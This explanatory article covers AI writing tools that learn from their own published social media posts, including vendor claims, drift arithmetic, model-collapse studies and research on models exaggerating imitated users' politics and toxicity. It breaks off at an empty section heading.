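# Generative tools that learn from their own published posts: feedback loops, drift and engagement

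## What is a writing tool that learns from its own posts?

Many people now write their social media posts with software that imitates their writing. The software runs on a language model, a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. To sound like a user, it draws on their published posts. At first, the user has written all of these posts themselves. After some months, many of them are drafts the tool produced, but it still treats them as samples of how the user writes.

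A writing tool that learns from its own posts is part of a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs become some of the data it later learns from. Researchers know such loops from two older settings, recommender systems and generative models. Recommender systems, which choose what people see in a feed, learn from clicks on items they chose to show. Generative models, which produce text or images, train partly on the output of other generative models. The writing tool combines both, because it generates posts and may also learn which ones the audience liked. As the loop repeats, the posts can change in theme and in style, including their length, tone, and ways of opening and closing. The main worries are that writers will come to sound alike, and that false or divisive material will become more common because it draws a reaction.

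### The loop, step by step

One turn of the loop runs from draft to review, then to publication, to the audience's reaction, and back to the tool.

The cycle begins when the writer asks for a post or a schedule triggers one. The tool assembles a prompt, the text sent to a language model with each request, from the topic, some instructions and usually something from the writer's past posts. The model returns a draft, and the writer throws it away, approves it unchanged or edits it, which puts some human wording back in. The post then goes out under the writer's name, and the platform's ranking system determines how many people see it. Those people click, like, reply, share, keep watching or scroll past, and the platform counts these reactions, which are known as engagement.

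After a post is published, its text joins the writer's archive and its engagement counts join the writer's statistics. A tool may use only the text, copying from the archive without preferring posts that did well, or it may use both. Any step that decides which posts people publish, see or reuse is a form of selection. These steps include the writer's approval, the platform's ranking and, if the vendor built it in, the tool's preference for well-liked posts.

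Some vendors advertise nearly the whole feedback loop. Bolta sells AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of several steps on their own. According to its product page, *Meet your AI Social Media Team*, the agents draft posts, the customer approves them, the system publishes them, and a "Performance Agent" turns the results into "the next thing to post". Customers can also set chosen workflows to publish automatically, without review. Bolta says most teams start by approving posts and later let the workflows they trust run unattended.

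In other cases, a person returns the results to the tool manually. In June 2026 Meta added an assistant for creators to Facebook, and Facebook's *Meet Creator Assistant* (2026) recommends a routine of posting something, asking the assistant to analyse how it did, and refining the next post accordingly. Even if the creator writes every word, the assistant's advice still depends on how people received posts that its earlier advice had shaped.

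### Four ways to learn from an archive

Tools use the returning posts in four main ways, some of which change the model's weights. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what a model writes, and training sets them. A model can also behave differently with the same weights if its prompt contains something new.

With retrieval, the tool searches the archive for past posts relevant to the new topic and adds a few of them to the prompt as samples. *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation* (Patel, Kini and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the standard method and tests a typical version. A small auxiliary model turns each past text and the new request into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The four past texts whose lists best match the request's go into the prompt, followed by a short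 instruction to follow their patterns. The test covered research abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts, using three language models and three measures of how much the generated text overlapped with what the user had actually written. Prompts with the four best matches scored higher than prompts with four random texts by the same user in all 27 comparisons.

So searching by topic is useful, but it also affects the feedback loop. Suppose a tool has recently written ten posts about remote work for someone who had seldom mentioned it. The next request about remote work will retrieve mostly the tool's own posts, even if they make up a small part of the archive.

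A tool can also keep a written style profile, a description of the writer's habits that goes into the prompt alongside the samples or in place of them. Patel and colleagues designed a profile with 28 entries, including sentence length, hedging, and how the writer opens and closes a text. For each entry the model records a pattern and quotes evidence from the samples, and for most it also lists habits to avoid. Drafts revised with the profile beat ordinary retrieval in 25 of the 27 comparisons, by about 10% on average, but drafts written from the profile alone did worse in all 27. Many products keep a simpler record, a memory of standing instructions such as "no em-dashes".

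A profile can turn a user's past habits into rules that the user doesn't always follow, and a loop could make this worse. Patel and colleagues checked some profiles against texts that the same users had written and the model had not seen. One profile, built from four impersonal abstracts, included an instruction to avoid the first person, but the user's next abstract contained "we propose" and "we derive". A tool that obeyed the profile would have left out the first person, and if its abstract had then gone into the archive, the next profile would have been based on even more impersonal text. The study kept the users' histories fixed and did not run that second round.

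Fine-tuning changes the weights of an already trained model by continuing its training on a smaller body of text, here the writer's archive, so that text of that kind becomes more probable. Reinforcement learning also changes the weights. The model makes many attempts, each attempt is scored, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. The score often comes from a reward model, which is trained to predict a number such as the click-through rate (the share of viewers who click). Meta has trained an ad-writing model in this way.

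Salemi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation*, combined the two. They first fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on texts by many users, with each user's earlier writing in the prompt. Then they had it write 32 versions of every text. A larger model scored each version on how closely it resembled what the user had written, and they kept only those with the top score, at most ten per text. They used these as training data for the next round, and ran three rounds in all. The resulting model scored on average 14.5% higher than one trained with fine-tuning alone.

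That procedure is itself a feedback loop, since the model trains on its own outputs. It made the imitation better because in every round the judge compared the outputs with a text the user had actually written, and that comparison determined which outputs were kept. A product that scored drafts by likes would use the same loop without checking the drafts against the user's own writing.

Retrieval and profiles leave the model's weights unchanged, while fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change them. For the writer, this mainly affects how to undo a mistake. Deleting posts from the archive or correcting the profile takes effect with the next draft, whereas a fine-tuned model keeps what it learned until someone restores an earlier copy or trains it again. The difference matters less for the feedback loop, because a model with frozen weights whose prompts always include its old posts still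 counts here as learning from its own output.

### What companies say their tools learn from

Vendors' pages are advertising, so they are good evidence of what a company offers but poor evidence of how its product works internally. They do show that every component of the feedback loop is available to buy.

Typefully, a service for writing and scheduling posts, has an assistant that automatically learns a user's style from published posts. According to Typefully's help page, *Writing Assistant*, it learns how the user starts posts, how long their sentences are, and which words and tone come naturally to them, and the match improves as the user publishes more. It also remembers preferences across conversations. Typefully's *Writing Assistant* announcement of February 2026 gives the sources as "writing samples and drafts", while an earlier copy gave them as "past posts". Drafts are a wider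 category, and because the assistant edits directly inside them, a draft may contain the assistant's sentences before anyone has decided to publish it.

Typefully also promises that it never uses customers' data for model training, but this only rules out using the data to change the model's weights. The assistant could still learn from its own posts through retrieval or profiles, and the company's description of voice learning and memory suggests that it does something like this.

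Bolta builds a "Voice Profile" from the brand's website, past content and stated preferences, then updates it when the customer approves, edits or rejects a post. Social9, a similar service, starts with the customer's best-performing posts and then learns from edits and from how content performs. Social9's *Brand Voice AI That Makes Every Post Sound Like You* promises a custom language model for each brand, which would mean fine-tuning, but the same page also mentions a "voice profile", which need not involve any training. Customers cannot tell from this which of the four methods Social9 uses.

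Hootsuite, one of the larger social media management companies, connects its assistant, Wisdom, to the customer's calendar and statistics, so Wisdom has performance figures available when it drafts posts. *AI social media assistant* (Rodrigue, 2026), on the company's blog, explains that such assistants can see past posts and analytics, and advises users to supply "a few posts that performed well" along with brand guidelines. Hootsuite's *Wisdom* page says that people stay in control of reviewing, approving and publishing.

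Visualize Value's *jackbutcher.md* (2026), a written style profile that anyone can use with any model, is also based on successful posts. It describes the style of Jack Butcher, who posts short aphorisms about business and design. Visualize Value scanned 50,796 tweets, kept the 13,962 that had performed well (a little over a quarter), and derived style rules from them, including a median length of nine words. The profile therefore leaves out traits found only in the other 36,834 tweets.

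Meta's Muse, a personal AI agent launched in September 2026, affects wording less directly. Meta's *Introducing Muse* describes an agent that learns from conversations and gets "sharper along the way". *How can Instagram creators use Muse AI agents?* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that it can offer recommendations and a "creative playbook" once a creator gives it access to their Instagram information. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, has suggested asking it for as many as 50 ideas, telling it which ones appeal, and repeating. He also recommended it for judging which posts have worked, according to *Instagram chief shares Muse tips for social media managers* (Hutchinson, 2026). For its AI tools more generally, Meta proposes a prompt that asks which content did best over the past month and what to change, with a new report every Monday (Axios, *Meta's new Mac app helps influencers and small biz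 harness AI*, 2026). Used this way, the loop acts mostly on themes and formats, so creators may keep writing in their own words while the reports narrow their range of subjects.

Typefully and Social9 describe how their tools learn but don't say whether the tools exclude posts they wrote themselves. Bolta and Hootsuite refer to "past content" and "past posts" without distinguishing who drafted them. A company whose customers draft and publish in the same application has the records to identify posts its tool wrote, and some companies may still exclude those posts without saying so. Posts that a user drafted in another program and pasted in would be much harder to identify.

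### A writer with 200 posts

The own-output share is the fraction of the material a tool learns from that the tool itself wrote, and it can rise quickly. Suppose a writer has published 200 posts, all their own work, and then starts publishing five tool-written posts a week and nothing else. If the tool learns from the whole archive, the share after *t* weeks is 5*t* / (200 + 5*t*). If it learns only from the latest 30 posts, the share is 5*t* / 30 until it reaches 1, where it stays.

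| Weeks of use | Tool-written posts | Share of whole archive | Share of latest 30 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 15 | 7% | 50% |
| 6 | 30 | 13% | 100% |
| 20 | 100 | 33% | 100% |
| 40 | 200 | 50% | 100% |
| 104 | 520 | 72% | 100% |

The whole archive takes 40 weeks to become half tool-written. The window of recent posts contains no human posts after six weeks, when 87% of the archive is still the writer's own. After another six weeks, the tool has written every post in the window at a time when the window had no human posts.

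OpenTweet's *Voice Learning*, for example, builds its profile from a window of the user's "recent posts", though OpenTweet doesn't specify how many. Using recent posts makes sense because people's interests change, and a post from six years ago may be a poor guide to how they write now. But the window fills soonest for the users who publish most, who also have the most to gain from the tool.

If the writer also keeps posting unaided, the tool-written share of the archive grows more slowly, and its share of a recent window stays below 100%. With two unaided posts a week beside the tool's five, the archive becomes half tool-written after about 67 weeks instead of 40, and the share in the recent window settles at five sevenths, or 71%. If the tool instead retrieved four posts at random from the archive, and the writer posted nothing unaided, about 59% of prompts would contain at least one tool-written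 post by week ten, and about 94% by week 40. Retrieving by topic could raise or lower these figures, depending on the topic. If the tool picks the most popular posts, the tool-written share depends on the audience, and could stay at zero for years or reach 100% in a month or two.

The example counts every tool-written post as entirely the tool's work, although many writers edit. The tool-written share also doesn't measure how much the tool's posts differ from the writer's. A tool that copied its user perfectly could reach a share of 100% with no visible effect, while one with strong tendencies of its own might change an account at 20%.

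### Drift, likeness and decay

People often run together three effects of AI-written text, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for the others.

Drift in one account is a change over time in a single writer's style or themes, which can be detected by comparing the writer's current posts with earlier ones. Growing likeness between accounts, usually called homogenisation, means that several writers' posts differ less from each other than they used to. Homogenisation can also mean a loss of variety within one writer's posts. Accounts can drift without becoming more alike. For example, one may grow terser each month while another grows more florid, which widens the difference between them.

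Creators' posts can also become more alike without a feedback loop. Two people who start using the same tool may sound more alike within a day, before it has learned from any of their posts, because both are now publishing the underlying model's turns of phrase. Shared advice has a similar effect. Besides a creator's own results, Facebook's assistant draws on trending audio and "top-performing content styles" across the platform, according to Meta's *Introducing Creator Assistant, Plus More Languages For AI Translations on Facebook*, and trends are much the same for everyone who asks.

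The decay of general models is a problem for the companies that train language models on text from the web. As more of that text comes from earlier models, later ones may lose variety and accuracy, which researchers call model collapse. Model collapse requires the model's weights to change, and it depends on the mix of text across the whole web, to which one writer's 260 posts a year add almost nothing. The writer in the example could drift a long way with a tool whose weights never change, and a general model could decay while a tool with a fixed set of 200 old posts kept imitating its user fairly well.

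The effects are connected because published posts are public, so other companies can collect them for training regardless of what the tool's vendor promises about its own use. The experiments on model collapse apply more directly to a single account, because a window of 30 recent posts is also a small sample that a machine repeatedly copies.

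## What happens if the tool reuses its posts without favouring any of them?

A tool that copies a writer's posts without favouring any of them can still lose the writer's rarer habits by chance. A habit here means anything a post either has or lacks, such as an opening question or a mention of a former job. Each batch of posts the tool learns from is a small sample of the writer's work. If a habit is missing from the sample, the tool cannot copy it, and the next posts will probably lack it too. This process is called neutral drift, a change in style or theme caused by repeatedly copying finite samples without favouring any kind of post.

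### How chance removes a habit

Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, worked out the mathematics for a body of text that a simple model repeatedly learns from and partly rewrites. In each round, the model replaces a fraction α of the text and leaves the rest alone. Riis counted words, but the same equations hold for posts if each new post copies one earlier post, picked at random, and has a habit whenever that earlier post had it. Suppose a share *p* of posts have the habit now, the new batch contains *M* posts, and *K* of those turn out to have it. The share in the next round, *p′*, is then

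*p′* = (1 − α)*p* + α*K*/*M*

*K* behaves like the number of heads in *M* tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability *p*. Its average is *Mp*, so *p′* equals *p* on average, and the habit has no tendency to become more or less common. The variance of *p′*, which measures how widely it scatters around that average, is α²*p*(1 − *p*)/*M*. The chance that the new batch contains no example of the habit is (1 − *p*)^*M*.

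If a habit appears in 2% of posts, the chance that a window of 30 posts contains no example of it is 0.98^30, or about 55%. About 33% of windows contain the habit once, and about 12% contain it more than once. One post in 30 is 3.3%, so every window that includes the habit is above the original 2%, which balances the windows without it. The average therefore stays at 2% even though the habit vanishes more often than not.

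If the writer wrote 30 posts unaided, the habit would also be missing from all of them 55% of the time. But the writer may use it again the next week, whereas a tool that learns only from those 30 posts has no record of it.

Biologists call this process genetic drift. In a finite population, each generation inherits a random sample of the previous generation's genes, so a rare variant can disappear even if it does no harm. When the model replaces all the text in every round (α = 1), Riis's equation for single words is exactly the Wright–Fisher model, the standard description of genetic drift.

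In that model, a variant eventually either disappears or takes over completely. Riis shows in an appendix, using a slightly different version of the equation, that a variant occupying *k* of *M* places takes over with probability *k*/*M* and otherwise disappears. A habit in 3 of 30 posts would have a 90% chance of vanishing and a 10% chance of ending up in every post. Replacing less text per round slows the process without changing these odds. A real window moves forward one post at a time, which gives the newest posts somewhat better odds, but the end states are the same. Because chance decides which habits survive, two accounts that start out alike could end up different, even as each loses variety.

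Riis also ran the loop on the works of Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin. The model chose each word from those that had followed the previous two words in its source text. After 12 rounds of full replacement, 47% of Doyle's vocabulary survived, 45% of Austen's and 41% of Darwin's. When the model replaced only a quarter of the text each round, 82% to 86% of each author's vocabulary survived.

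Phrases survived at a lower rate than words, because a phrase is lost if any of its words disappears or if the words stop appearing in that order. Under full replacement, about 21% of Doyle's three-word sequences survived, and about 17% of the other two writers'. By the same reasoning, a combination of habits, such as a certain kind of joke after a certain kind of opening, should disappear from a writer's posts before either habit does. Riis's model is far simpler than a modern language model, and he presents these runs as illustrations of the theorem.

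Drift can also remove things a writer doesn't want. In a small test, Riis added variant spellings to Austen's text, and the loop removed many of them, along with some of Austen's rare but correct words.

### Why a small archive loses habits faster than the web

The chance that a random sample contains no example of a habit depends heavily on the sample's size. The table gives this chance, calculated as (1 − *p*)^*M*, where *p* is the share of posts with the habit and *M* is the number of posts sampled.

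| Share of posts with the habit | 4 posts | 30 posts | 200 posts | 1 million posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 92% | 55% | 2% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 98% | 86% | 37% | 0% |

A habit's share also moves less from round to round in a large body of text, because the variance is divided by *M*. With full replacement, a share of 2% typically moves by about 2.6 percentage points in one round if the batch has 30 posts, and by about 0.014 percentage points if it has a million.

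The forms at serious risk in any round are those that occur about once or less in the whole sample. Riis gives the example of a word that appears once in 100,000 words, which has roughly a 37% chance of disappearing in a single round. In a text collection the size of the web, the forms at risk are so rare that few readers would miss them. In a window of 30 posts, they include anything the writer does less than about 3% of the time, and a regular reader could easily recognise such a habit.

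In Riis's model a lost word can never return, because the current text is the only source of words. On a social media account, a lost habit can return. It may survive in older posts outside the window, where a tool that searches the whole archive could find it. The writer can also bring it back in an unaided post or an edit. The language model could bring it back too, since it learned from far more text than one account. But without examples, the language model would open a post with a question about as often as it does for anyone else, which may be much more or less often than this writer did.

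If the tool copies from the whole archive and nobody deletes anything, the habit can't disappear from the archive. Take the writer with 200 posts, four of which have the habit, and suppose each new post copies one chosen at random from everything published so far. Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn. The habit's share moves around at first and then settles, because each new post is an ever smaller part of the total. It settles at 2% on average, the same as its starting share, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. The same copying rule usually erases the habit when the tool copies only from a recent window.

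### Model collapse and what happens to the original data

Whether the old material stays available is also the main issue in research on model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) divided the process into two stages. The model first loses rare material, and later its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less. They identified finite sampling as the main cause and the limits of models and training methods as secondary causes.

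Their language experiment fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They split the text into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They then trained the next generation on this artificial dataset, which was the same size as the original. When they kept none of the original text, perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts real text less well, rose from 20 to 28. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original text in every generation, performance fell only slightly.

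The model wrote its text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random. This favoured common wording, so the drift was not purely neutral.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that such results depend on discarding the old data. They trained small language models from scratch on simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and had each model write a new dataset of the same size for the next. When the new stories replaced the old ones, each generation predicted the original stories less well, but when they were added to the old ones, later generations predicted the originals as well as before or better.

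Adding data also gives later models more to learn from, so the team tried datasets that grew at the same rate but contained only generated stories. Models trained on these still got worse, though more slowly, which suggests that the original stories, and not just the amount of text, protected the models. The protection was weaker in an image model trained on photographs of faces. Its error rose slowly over the generations even when the team kept the original photographs. It kept producing major differences between faces, such as gender, but seemed to stop producing minor details such as glasses and accessories.

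Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, added a third arrangement, in which all data accumulates but each model trains on a fixed-size random sample of it. They tested all three arrangements on language models and on simple statistical models, which they ran for 100 rounds with 10 to 1,000 samples per round. In one language experiment, they fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights, on about 12,500 examples in the first round. Each arrangement resembles a kind of writing tool.

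| Arrangement | Data for each round | Similar writing tool | Result for Kazdan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | Only the newest generated batch | One that uses the latest 30 posts, once all 30 are tool-written | Error kept growing |
| Accumulate | All original and generated data | One that fine-tunes on the whole archive or builds a profile from all of it | Error stayed bounded |
| Accumulate and sample | A fixed-size random sample of all the data | One that retrieves a few posts from the whole archive | Error grew slowly, and usually levelled off above the "accumulate" level |

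Kazdan and colleagues calculated exactly how much variety remains in the simplest case, a bell curve. If the process starts with *n* original data points and every round adds *n* more, the expected variance settles at sin(π/√*n*) / (π/√*n*) times its original value. For example, if a writer's post lengths follow a bell curve and *n* is 30, about 95% of the variance would remain however many rounds were run, and the average length would typically end up about a quarter of a standard deviation from its starting value. If each batch instead replaces the last, the variance eventually falls to zero and the average keeps drifting.

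The accumulating loop is stable because each new batch is a smaller share of the data than the one before. The batch added in round 20 makes up about a twentieth of the data, so its sampling errors barely change the overall data, and the errors from all later rounds add up to a finite amount.

Both teams consider replacement unrealistic for the web, since nobody deletes old pages each time a company trains a new model. But a writing tool with a recent-posts window does stop learning from its old posts, so the more pessimistic experiments are the better guide to such a tool.

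Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* that researchers disagree partly because they define collapse differently. Some say a model has collapsed only if its error grows without limit. Others also count a lasting disadvantage compared with training on real data, and by that standard mixing in real data isn't enough unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. A writer's posts might settle into a stable style that is still noticeably unlike their own, which would count as collapse only under the second definition. A guarantee that error stays bounded is therefore more useful to a company training a general model than to someone who wants to sound like themselves.

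The effect of adding generated text also depends on the amount of original data. Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned the 2-billion-weight Gemma model on different mixtures of real and generated text. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding a modest amount of generated text improved the model's predictions of real text, and about 1,024 generated examples worked best. With more than 1,024 real examples, generated text almost always made the predictions worse. A writer with 200 posts is in the range where generated text helped, but the benefit may not carry over to a tool fine-tuned only on those posts. The generated text in the experiment came from a model trained on the full set of about 12,500 examples, so it carried information that the small sample lacked. The writer's tool has no such extra information about the writer.

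### Which posts shift fastest

Different kinds of social media text respond differently to a loop. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) ran 20-generation loops on tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs. In each generation they took a fresh language model with 1 to 2 billion weights, fine-tuned it on 4,000 texts from a growing pool (8,000 human texts in the first generation), and added its output to the pool along with new human texts. They then measured quality, as rated by a larger model, and semantic diversity, or how much the texts differ in meaning.

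With a general collection of tweets, the loop had almost no effect when one in 16 of the added texts was synthetic. The losses grew at one in eight and again at one in four, then levelled off when about half the added texts were synthetic. A writer who publishes two unaided posts for every five from the tool has a synthetic share of 71%, well above that level. Reducing the share to one in eight would take 35 unaided posts for every five from the tool. These results come from one dataset and small models, so they do not establish safe limits for a product.

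To find out why some texts degraded more, the team split four of their collections into 800 clusters and ran two loops on each. Clusters with more varied wording (greater lexical diversity) tended to lose more quality and semantic diversity. This was the most consistent result, and it fits the arithmetic of drift, because varied wording includes many forms that appear only once or twice. Longer texts also tended to lose more quality. Clusters that covered a wider range of meanings lost less quality, and clusters of better-written texts lost less of both quality and diversity. If the pattern carries over to single accounts, someone who writes about many subjects in plain, repetitive language is at less risk than someone who writes about one subject in a varied vocabulary.

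Kovač and colleagues also trained models on all three kinds of text at once and asked for each kind separately. Of the 21 statistically significant links between properties of the human text and later losses, only three linked the properties of one kind of text to losses in another. A tool that writes both short posts and long articles for one person might therefore drift differently in each, if its instructions keep the two apart.

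The models also shifted in a consistent direction, which neutral drift can't explain. In loops that began with tweets by US senators, strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing tweets became rarer and politically neutral ones more common. When the human tweets were strongly left-wing or strongly right-wing, the average lean moved towards the centre. Loops that began with moderately left-wing tweets moved further left, and those that began with moderately right-wing tweets ended up leaning left. Riis's result that the average stays unchanged assumes faithful copying, but these models had tendencies of their own.

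The choice of model also affects the speed of drift. *Break Step* (2026) describes loops in which each generation fine-tunes a fresh copy of a base model on 2,100 passages that the previous generation wrote. Among models of 1 to 4 billion weights, StableLM-2-1.6B was one of the fastest to lose lexical diversity and SmolLM2-1.7B was the slowest, despite being almost the same size. These loops weren't neutral either, because a quality filter chose the passages and the experimenters reused the same random seed. Still, they suggest that a vendor could change how fast its customers' posts drift by switching models.

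### Tools that never retrain

Most of these experiments changed a model's weights, but many writing tools only put old posts into a prompt. Vats, Crandall and Goree (2026) studied a close parallel with images in *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models*. They trained an image generator once and then froze it. They gave it a numerical description of an image, had it generate a new image from that description, and described the new image the same way. They repeated this for 250 rounds with handwritten digits and 50 with photographs of animals.

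The images changed quickly at first and then settled. In the later rounds, each generation was statistically similar to the one before, though far from the originals. The digits lost fine detail slowly and stayed recognisable for many rounds. The animals kept rough signs of their category but merged into tangled shapes. Vats and colleagues call this settling "neural resonance", after the way a room strengthens certain tones when someone plays a recording in it, records the result and plays that back, over and over.

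They argue that resonance requires two conditions: the output must eventually stop depending on the starting point, and repeated passes must compress the images' internal descriptions into fewer dimensions. Not every loop met both. When they used a pair of frozen models to turn horses into zebras and back for 200 rounds, the end state depended on the starting image. A generator that they retrained from scratch each round, without category labels, was still drifting after 100 rounds. So a frozen model doesn't guarantee that a loop will settle in one place, and one that does settle may still lose what its user cared about.

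*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) predicts where a frozen text model would settle. The study ran 100 chains of 12 steps with GPT-4, feeding each answer into the next prompt. It treats the model as a Bayesian learner, which combines the examples in the prompt with a prior, its expectations before it reads them. In theory, a chain of such learners eventually produces answers that reflect only the prior, whatever the first example was. The model stays as capable as ever because it isn't retrained, but the writer's influence on it fades.

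For a rough estimate of how quickly that could happen, suppose the model's prior counts for as much as ten posts and the prompt contains the latest 30. Each time the tool's posts replace the whole window, three quarters of the gap between the writer's rate and the model's default remains, on average. If a writer opens 50% of posts with a question and the model would do so 10% of the time, the rate falls to 40% after one turnover and about 17% after six. At five posts a week, six turnovers take 36 weeks. The weight of ten posts is an assumption, and real models may not behave like Bayesian learners. But even a mild pull towards the default would soon matter more than chance, because it acts in the same direction every time.

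More direct evidence comes from *RAG Collapse* (2026), which reports that language models' responses collapse when the documents they retrieve are ones they wrote themselves. The paper explains drift with a die. If ten rolls happen to include no 2, and someone reweights the die to match those rolls, it can never land on 2 again. Unlike the die, a frozen language model can still produce wording that its samples lack, but the samples can still narrow, and the range of what it usually writes can narrow with them.

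Two features of writing tools should slow the process compared with these closed loops. Each request brings in a topic from outside, which refreshes the subject matter but not the sentence length or the style of opening. A tool that searches the whole archive can also still find the writer's early posts. This helps preserve habits specific to one subject, such as how someone writes about their children, while the tool has written little about that subject.

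## Does a model that imitates a person exaggerate that person?

Neutral drift has no particular direction because it assumes that the tool copies a writer's habits faithfully, but language models often don't. Given samples of someone's posts, a model may reproduce the most noticeable traits more often or more strongly than the person did. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) call this generative exaggeration and measure it in imitations of real people on X (formerly Twitter).

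### Imitations of 1,186 people

The team took a public collection of 21 million interactions about the 2024 US presidential election and selected 1,186 users with at least 50 earlier tweets. These users had written 3,893 replies to other tweets. The team had language models imitate each user and reply to the same tweets, so that each imitation could be compared with the user's own reply.

The study used six models, a larger and a smaller one from each of Google, Mistral and DeepSeek, and gave each two kinds of prompt. One contained only the user's political leaning, as a number between −1 (left) and 1 (right). The other contained the user's name, short biography and 30 past tweets instead of the number, much as a writing tool puts old posts into a prompt.

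An automatic classifier then labelled each reply pro-Democratic, pro-Republican or neutral, meaning that it didn't explicitly support either side. When DeepSeek's larger model had only the user's political label, about 45% of its replies for Republican users were pro-Republican, compared with 95% when it had past tweets. For neutral users, 71% of its replies were neutral with only the label, but with past tweets this fell to 13%, so most replies explicitly supported one side.

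Of the human replies, 48% were neutral. The table gives the percentage of neutral replies for the models, calculated from the paper's reply counts for all users combined.

| Model | Neutral replies, political label only | Neutral replies, past tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google, larger) | 30% | 36% |
| Gemma 3 (Google, smaller) | 38% | 18% |
| Mistral, larger | 57% | 13% |
| Mistral, smaller | 27% | 7% |
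| DeepSeek, larger | 54% | 8% |
| DeepSeek, smaller | 44% | 13% |

When given users' past tweets, all six models were neutral less often than people, and all but Gemini 2.0 Flash were neutral less often than they had been with the label. Nudo and colleagues judged that Gemini 2.0 Flash reproduced the users' politics best when it had their tweets.

Pro-Democratic replies replaced most of the missing neutral ones. When DeepSeek's larger model was given past tweets, 63% of its replies were pro-Democratic, compared with 20% of people's, while its pro-Republican share was slightly below theirs. Many users may have leaned Democratic but often replied neutrally, or the model itself may have a leaning. We can't tell from the totals which explanation is right. The team also concluded that the models caricatured right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones, but this can't be tested with the totals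 because they don't group replies by user.

Past tweets did make the models' vocabulary more realistic. The team compared the number of different words with the total. Over a few tweets, the models often looked more varied than people, but over a larger collection they repeated words more. In pro-Republican replies, people used 4,434 different words out of 11,550. DeepSeek's larger model used 2,793 out of 12,748 with the label and 3,671 out of 11,782 with past tweets. A vendor that tested only vocabulary would conclude that past tweets had improved the imitation and would miss their effect on its politics.

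The team measured toxicity with Perspective, a Google service that rates how likely a comment is to drive people out of a discussion, and counted replies scoring above 0.6 as toxic. About 5% of the human replies were toxic. When given only the label, all the models produced a small fraction of toxic replies. The fraction rose when they were given past tweets, and for Google's models it exceeded the human level.

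The team also ranked each reply's toxicity against the 30 tweets in its prompt. A faithful imitator's replies would be more toxic than the median tweet about half the time, but replies from nearly all the models tended to rank higher. Replies from Google's models were often at least as toxic as the most toxic tweet in the prompt. This comparison is especially relevant to a feedback loop because it measures the output against the posts the model was imitating.

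The cause of a distortion can be hard to identify, as emojis and hashtags show. Among pro-Democratic replies, about 13% of the human ones contained an emoji and 4% a hashtag. When DeepSeek's larger model was given past tweets, the share of its replies with emojis rose from 39% to 66%, and the rainbow emoji appeared nearly 20 times as often as in human replies. But the same tweets lowered the share with hashtags from 83% to 71%, so the heavy use of hashtags came mostly from the model itself.

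These results come from single replies about US politics, with a requested limit of 100 characters and one prompt wording for each condition. The prompt with past tweets also told the model that the biography reflected the user's ideology, which may have encouraged partisan replies. All six models predate mid-2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Nudo and colleagues suggest that training gives extra weight to slogans and other loud political language because such language helps predict the surrounding text, but they didn't test this explanation.

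### What repetition could do

Nudo and colleagues ran only one round of imitation. In a feedback loop, the exaggerated posts would become samples for the next round, and the model could exaggerate them again.

A simple calculation shows how this might add up. Let *x*(*t*) be the strength of a trait in the material the tool learns from after *t* turns of the loop, starting from *x*(0) in the writer's own posts. The own-output share is *a*. The exaggeration factor *g* is how much stronger the trait is in the tool's posts than in the posts it imitates, so a faithful copy has a *g* of 1. If the writer's own posts keep the trait at its original strength, then

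*x*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *a*)*x*(0) + *a*·*g*·*x*(*t*)

When *a*·*g* is less than 1, the trait settles at (1 − *a*) / (1 − *a*·*g*) times its original strength. When *a*·*g* is greater than 1, the trait grows until something else limits it. The table uses a *g* of 1.2, or 20% exaggeration per turn.

| Own-output share | After 5 turns | After 10 turns | After 20 turns | Where it settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
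| 50% | 1.23 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 times the original |
| 80% | 1.74 | 2.34 | 3.23 | 5 times the original |
| 90% | 2.06 | 3.61 | 9.24 | Keeps growing |

This arithmetic is illustrative, and the value of *g* is assumed. The study of X users doesn't give a single value, because its results varied by trait and model, and most of them compared the imitations with people's replies rather than with the samples in the prompt.

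The calculation does show that a few human posts can make a large difference. With a *g* of 1.2, the trait keeps growing instead of settling once the tool's share of posts passes 83%. For the writer with two unaided posts for every five from the tool (71%), the trait would settle at twice its original strength. If the same writer published nothing unaided and the tool learned only from the latest 30 posts, the trait would double after those 30 posts had been replaced about four times, which would take 24 weeks at five posts a week, and it would then continue to grow.

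The figures describe the material the tool learns from, and the tool's own posts are even stronger. When those posts make up 50% of the material, the material settles at 1.25 times the original strength and the posts settle at 1.5 times.

The equation leaves out the limits on real traits. No habit can appear in more than 100% of posts, and DeepSeek's replies for Republican users almost reached that ceiling in one round. Hostility or enthusiasm can keep rising even once it is in every post, though the writer may start rejecting drafts. The factor could also shrink as a trait becomes extreme. On the other hand, writers may pick up habits from the tool, and their unaided posts would then no longer hold the trait at its original strength.

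### When the model's default style wins

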